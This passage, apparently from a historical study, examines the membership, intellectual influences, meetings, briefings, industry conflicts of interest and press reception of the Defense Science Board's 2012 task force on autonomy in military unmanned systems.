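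The Defense Science Board responded with its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). According to Llorens, in *Defense Science Board Summer Study on Autonomy*, the study's members found "potential perils" as well as substantial benefits. C4ISRNET (2016) reported that they also pointed out that the 2012 directive did not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons but required a much more rigorous review before anyone developed them.

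The Pentagon also returned to the question about adversaries. On 18 June 2018 Michael Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering, ordered a task force on "counter autonomy", meaning defense against an enemy's autonomous systems. Inside Defense reported that the task force would assess the threat to US forces and the gaps in American capabilities, and recommend requirements for new weapons. The 2012 task force had found little evidence that anyone was planning for such a threat and had urged the Pentagon to make it a high priority. Griffin's request overlaps heavily with the fifth task of the 2010 charter, so the Pentagon apparently still had no satisfactory answer eight years later.

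## The members and how they produced the report

In the charter, the under secretary named as co-chairs Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and James Shields, who ran the nonprofit Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts. The task force had ten other members, including David Woods. Many of the report's arguments about people and machines come from Woods and from work that he and Murphy had already published.

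### The co-chairs

Murphy's specialty was sending small robots into collapsed buildings. According to Texas A&M's *Robin Murphy* (2010), she trained as a mechanical engineer, worked in industry for several years and then earned a doctorate in computer science. At first she thought artificial intelligence for robots was "totally ludicrous". In 1995 she was working on robots for other planets when she watched news reports of the Oklahoma City bombing and the Kobe earthquake. She decided that the light, rugged machines engineers were proposing for Mars could search rubble instead.

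On 11 September 2001 Murphy drove to New York with three graduate students and a van of robots, and her team made the first recorded use of rescue robots in a disaster. On the way, they realized that they had never worked out what a robot should do once it found a survivor. When they later took turns playing victims, the robots frightened them. Better steering software would not have solved either problem, and the same is often true of the problems the task force complained about in military drones. Murphy also co-chaired a 2001 study of human-robot interaction for DARPA and the National Science Foundation, as she recalled in *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a post for CRASAR, the rescue-robot center she directed.

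Shields was a manager with two degrees in electrical engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He joined Draper in 2001 as vice president of programs, according to Slice of MIT's *Inspired by Fraternity Experience, MIT Alumnus Led Draper Labs into New Fields*, and became its president five years later. The laboratory develops guidance, navigation and control technology for spacecraft and weapons. A notice from Draper (2010) lists him as a member of the Defense Science Board, and he had served on its earlier drone study.

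### The other members

Murphy was one of five university researchers among the twelve. Adele Howe of Colorado State University worked on automated planning, Raymond Mooney of the University of Texas at Austin worked on machine learning and language, and Woods of Ohio State University worked on the safety of automation. Kevin Parker of Harvard was a bioengineer and Army reserve officer who had served in Afghanistan, so he may have been the unnamed member who studied route clearance there in 2009.

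Three members worked for large defense companies: Kenneth Israel for Lockheed Martin, Alexis Livanos for Northrop Grumman and Robert Tenney for BAE Systems. The remaining three were Brent Appleby of DARPA, James McCarthy of the Air Force Academy and John Nathman, an independent consultant. Israel and McCarthy were retired Air Force generals, and Nathman was a retired admiral. Israel had run the Pentagon's airborne reconnaissance office in the 1990s, when the Predator was new. The panel had no retired general from the Army or the Marine Corps, although ground robots were mainly the concern of those two services.

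The task force recommended research in six fields, and its members specialized in at least four of them. Howe worked on planning, Mooney on learning and natural language, and Murphy on human-robot interaction. The overlap probably arose both because the Pentagon chose people to cover the important fields and because those people thought their own fields were important.

John Foster, whom the Defense Science Board listed under Northrop Grumman, and Anita Jones of the University of Virginia assisted the members as senior advisers. Each had once headed the Pentagon's research and engineering office. The executive secretary, Navy Captain Dylan Schmorrow, worked in that office during the study. The charter had also named a second executive secretary, James Durham, but he does not appear on the final list. The task force later recommended that the head of the research and engineering office coordinate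 the services' autonomy research. The office was the obvious choice for this role, although both senior advisers and the executive secretary had ties to it.

### The influence of David Woods

Woods is an author or editor of 20 of the roughly 100 entries in the report's bibliography. Murphy's name is on three, including one written with Woods, and none of the other ten members appears. Scholars who help compile a bibliography will remember their own papers, so this count proves little by itself, and the report's ideas are better evidence.

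In 2011, while the task force was working, Woods and Robert Hoffman published a paper on five fundamental trade-offs that limit how well people and machines perform together. The task force's reference framework also has five trade-offs, and the paper is probably their source. The first footnote in the executive summary cites a book by Woods and Erik Hollnagel to support the claim that current designs produce brittle machines.

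Murphy and Woods had set out their shared view a year before the study began. Murphy and Woods (2009), in *Beyond Asimov*, criticized the three laws of robotics that Isaac Asimov invented for his science fiction, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself, in that order of priority. The laws assume that a robot can make moral decisions. Robots in 2009 could not even recognize people reliably, and in law a robot was a product, for which its owner or manufacturer was liable. Murphy and Woods therefore proposed three laws of their own:

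1. People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly.

The third law deals with sudden handovers to a person who has not been following events, a danger that Woods had studied in aviation. Designers who expect few surprises tend to neglect it. In Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics* (2009), Woods gave the example of a robot that should not drive off a ledge unless a person needs it to. He admitted that the new laws were "a little more boring" than Asimov's, and Murphy reported that they drew hate mail.

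Several of the paper's points reappear in the 2012 report. Murphy and Woods complained that robots did not routinely return home when they lost their radio signal, and the task force later made much the same complaint about the military services. The paper criticized manufacturers for blaming accidents on human error when the machine had been running by itself. The task force put "human error" in quotation marks and treated such verdicts as a possible result of careless design. Murphy and Woods and the task force also both argued that machines with more autonomy need more coordination with people, because people and machines each have to keep track of what the other is doing.

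The first law had less effect. The task force complained about companies that ignored their ethical responsibilities, but none of its main recommendations sets a legal or ethical standard. Murphy and Woods had also criticized robotics researchers who preferred asking forgiveness to asking permission. Their example was a Carnegie Mellon team that set out in 1995 to cross the country in a self-driving car without all the necessary permits and had to stop in Kansas. The under secretary's charter, by contrast, described regulation as one of the difficulties of introducing new systems quickly.

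### The timetable

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 March 2010 | The under secretary signs the charter |
| 11–12 May 2011 | The full Board discusses interim findings from its task forces |
| October 2011 | The task force finishes gathering information |
| 22–23 February 2012 | The full Board again discusses interim findings |
| 11 June 2012 | The co-chairs sign their memorandum |
| 19 July 2012 | The Board's chairman endorses all the findings and forwards the report |
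| End of August 2012 | The report becomes public |

The members spent about 18 months gathering information, whereas the earlier drone study held all its meetings within eight months. They kept reading after October 2011. Their bibliography includes papers from 2012 and a DARPA web page accessed on 29 March 2012, two years after the under secretary signed the charter.

It is unclear whether the full Board discussed autonomy at either of the meetings in the table. Their notices, the Federal Register's *Closed Meeting of the Defense Science Board* (2011) and *Defense Science Board; Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* (2012), refer only to "ongoing Task Force activities".

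Web searches turn up no Federal Register notice for the task force's own meetings, though the Register's full index may contain one. The Federal Register's *Defense Science Board; Task Force on Nuclear Treaty Monitoring and Verification* (2010) gives meeting dates for that group and for another on surveillance in counterinsurgency. Both met in closed session at the offices of Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a defense contractor that also supplied three support staff for the autonomy study. The lack of a notice would not necessarily have broken any rule, because federal regulations let a group gather information for its parent committee without announcing each meeting. Without a notice, though, nobody outside can tell when or how often the members met.

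### The 24 briefings

The report has a list of the briefings with titles, speakers and organizations, but without dates or summaries.

| Organization | Briefings | Speakers and subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 5 | Generals on intelligence, long-term drone plans and operations at Creech; the chief scientist; the service's Scientific Advisory Board |
| Navy | 4 | Marine vehicles, and three research bodies |
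| Army | 3 | Capabilities, a 25-year roadmap and collision avoidance |
| Marine Corps | 1 | Plans for ground vehicles |
| DARPA | 2 | Research programs, and "Musings on Autonomy" |
| Pentagon-wide offices | 2 | The department's unmanned programs, and the joint center for unmanned aircraft |
| Companies | 6 | Boeing, General Atomics, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and QinetiQ |
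| Trade association | 1 | The Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International |

Seven of the 24 briefings came from industry. The trade association's talk was called "Removing Systemic Barriers to Autonomous Systems", which is close to the wording of the charter's seventh task. The members therefore heard about the barriers from a group whose companies would gain from their removal. The Air Force gave more briefings than any other service, which may help explain why the Predator is so prominent in the report. Most of the government speakers were planners, researchers or senior officers. The list of speakers includes no junior operators, although the member who went to Afghanistan had interviewed some.

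Werner Dahm, the Air Force's chief scientist, briefed the members, and they quoted his *Technology Horizons* at length. They agreed with Dahm that the certification of adaptive software had to change, but doubted it was worth formally proving how a machine would behave in a nearly infinite number of situations. They thought the designers' hidden assumptions would probably cause more trouble than the conditions the designers had covered. They preferred continuous trials in the real world, like DARPA's races for driverless cars, where teams had failed on a simple desert course before succeeding there and later on city streets.

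No speaker on the list came from a legal, ethics or arms-control body, though these subjects may still have come up in discussion or in a briefing with a general title. The members knew some of the literature, since they cited Ronald Arkin's book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* and the paper by Murphy and Woods. Still, a military lawyer could have explained the purpose of the rules of engagement that they found too restrictive.

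### Conflicts of interest

Northrop Grumman had an employee on the task force, as well as a senior adviser and a briefer. Lockheed Martin had a member and a briefer, and BAE Systems had a member. All three companies sold military equipment to the department they were advising.

The under secretary wrote in the charter that he did not expect the task force to go into "particular matters" under section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, or to put any member in the position of a procurement official. Section 208 makes it a crime for federal employees, including many part-time advisers, to work on a particular matter that affects their own finances or their employer's. A contract award is the clearest example of a particular matter, while a broad policy question usually is not one. Regulations also let advisory committee members work on general matters that affect their employer only as one of a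 class of companies.

The sentence was a forecast, and the report doesn't list the members' financial interests or say whether anyone recused themselves from a discussion. The task force's work also came fairly close to specific interests. It considered who should own the software on unmanned vehicles, which relatively few companies made, and it used the Predator as its main example of waste. The Predator's manufacturer, General Atomics, briefed the members, but none of them worked there. The task force may have chosen the Predator simply because it was famous.

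There is a good case for including people from industry. The charter asked whether companies were informed and motivated enough to build autonomous systems, and their engineers knew unpublished details about costs and failed designs. Without them, the panel might have recommended something nobody could build, and they held only three of the twelve seats.

The task force recommended that the government own autonomy software, which would have weakened the control that manufacturers such as Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin had over their own vehicles, so the recommendations do not look like the work of a contractors' lobby. Laboratories and universities stood to gain. In their June 2012 briefing, Murphy and Shields advised the Pentagon to draw more on "academia, not-for-profit laboratories and industry". Shields ran a not-for-profit laboratory and later described shrinking defense budgets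 as a challenge for it. Murphy held a professorship named for Raytheon, a missile manufacturer, and the Army had funded Woods's share of the 2009 paper he wrote with Murphy.

None of this shows that anyone gave dishonest advice, but the three company employees were not the only members with a stake in Pentagon spending. Federal law also requires advisory committees to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view. The task force was reasonably balanced between universities and industry, but few if any members appear to have worked professionally on whether the Pentagon should want more autonomy at all.

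### The release and the first coverage

The public learned of the study largely through Steven Aftergood, who wrote about government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists. Aftergood described the report as "released last week", and the Pentagon had approved it for unlimited distribution, although the reporter Spencer Ackerman made it sound like a leak by writing that Aftergood had "recently acquired" it.

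In his notice for the Federation of American Scientists, Aftergood began with the advice to use autonomy more aggressively, but he devoted much of the notice to the problems. He quoted the warnings about brittle designs and friendly-fire deaths, and mentioned the obstacles that proprietary software created. He also included easily missed details, such as the forecast of up to 2,000 analysts for each orbit.

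Ackerman focused on distrust of military robots. He found it surprising that the Board partly blamed their slow progress on the people who worked with them, some of whom doubted that the machines would operate as commanded. He linked this distrust to wartime haste, writing that war was "not always the best place to beta-test". On 12 September, Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former senior Justice Department official, shared the story with readers interested in national security law in *Defense Science Board on Autonomous Systems* (Goldsmith 2012). He quoted Ackerman at length and added no legal comment.
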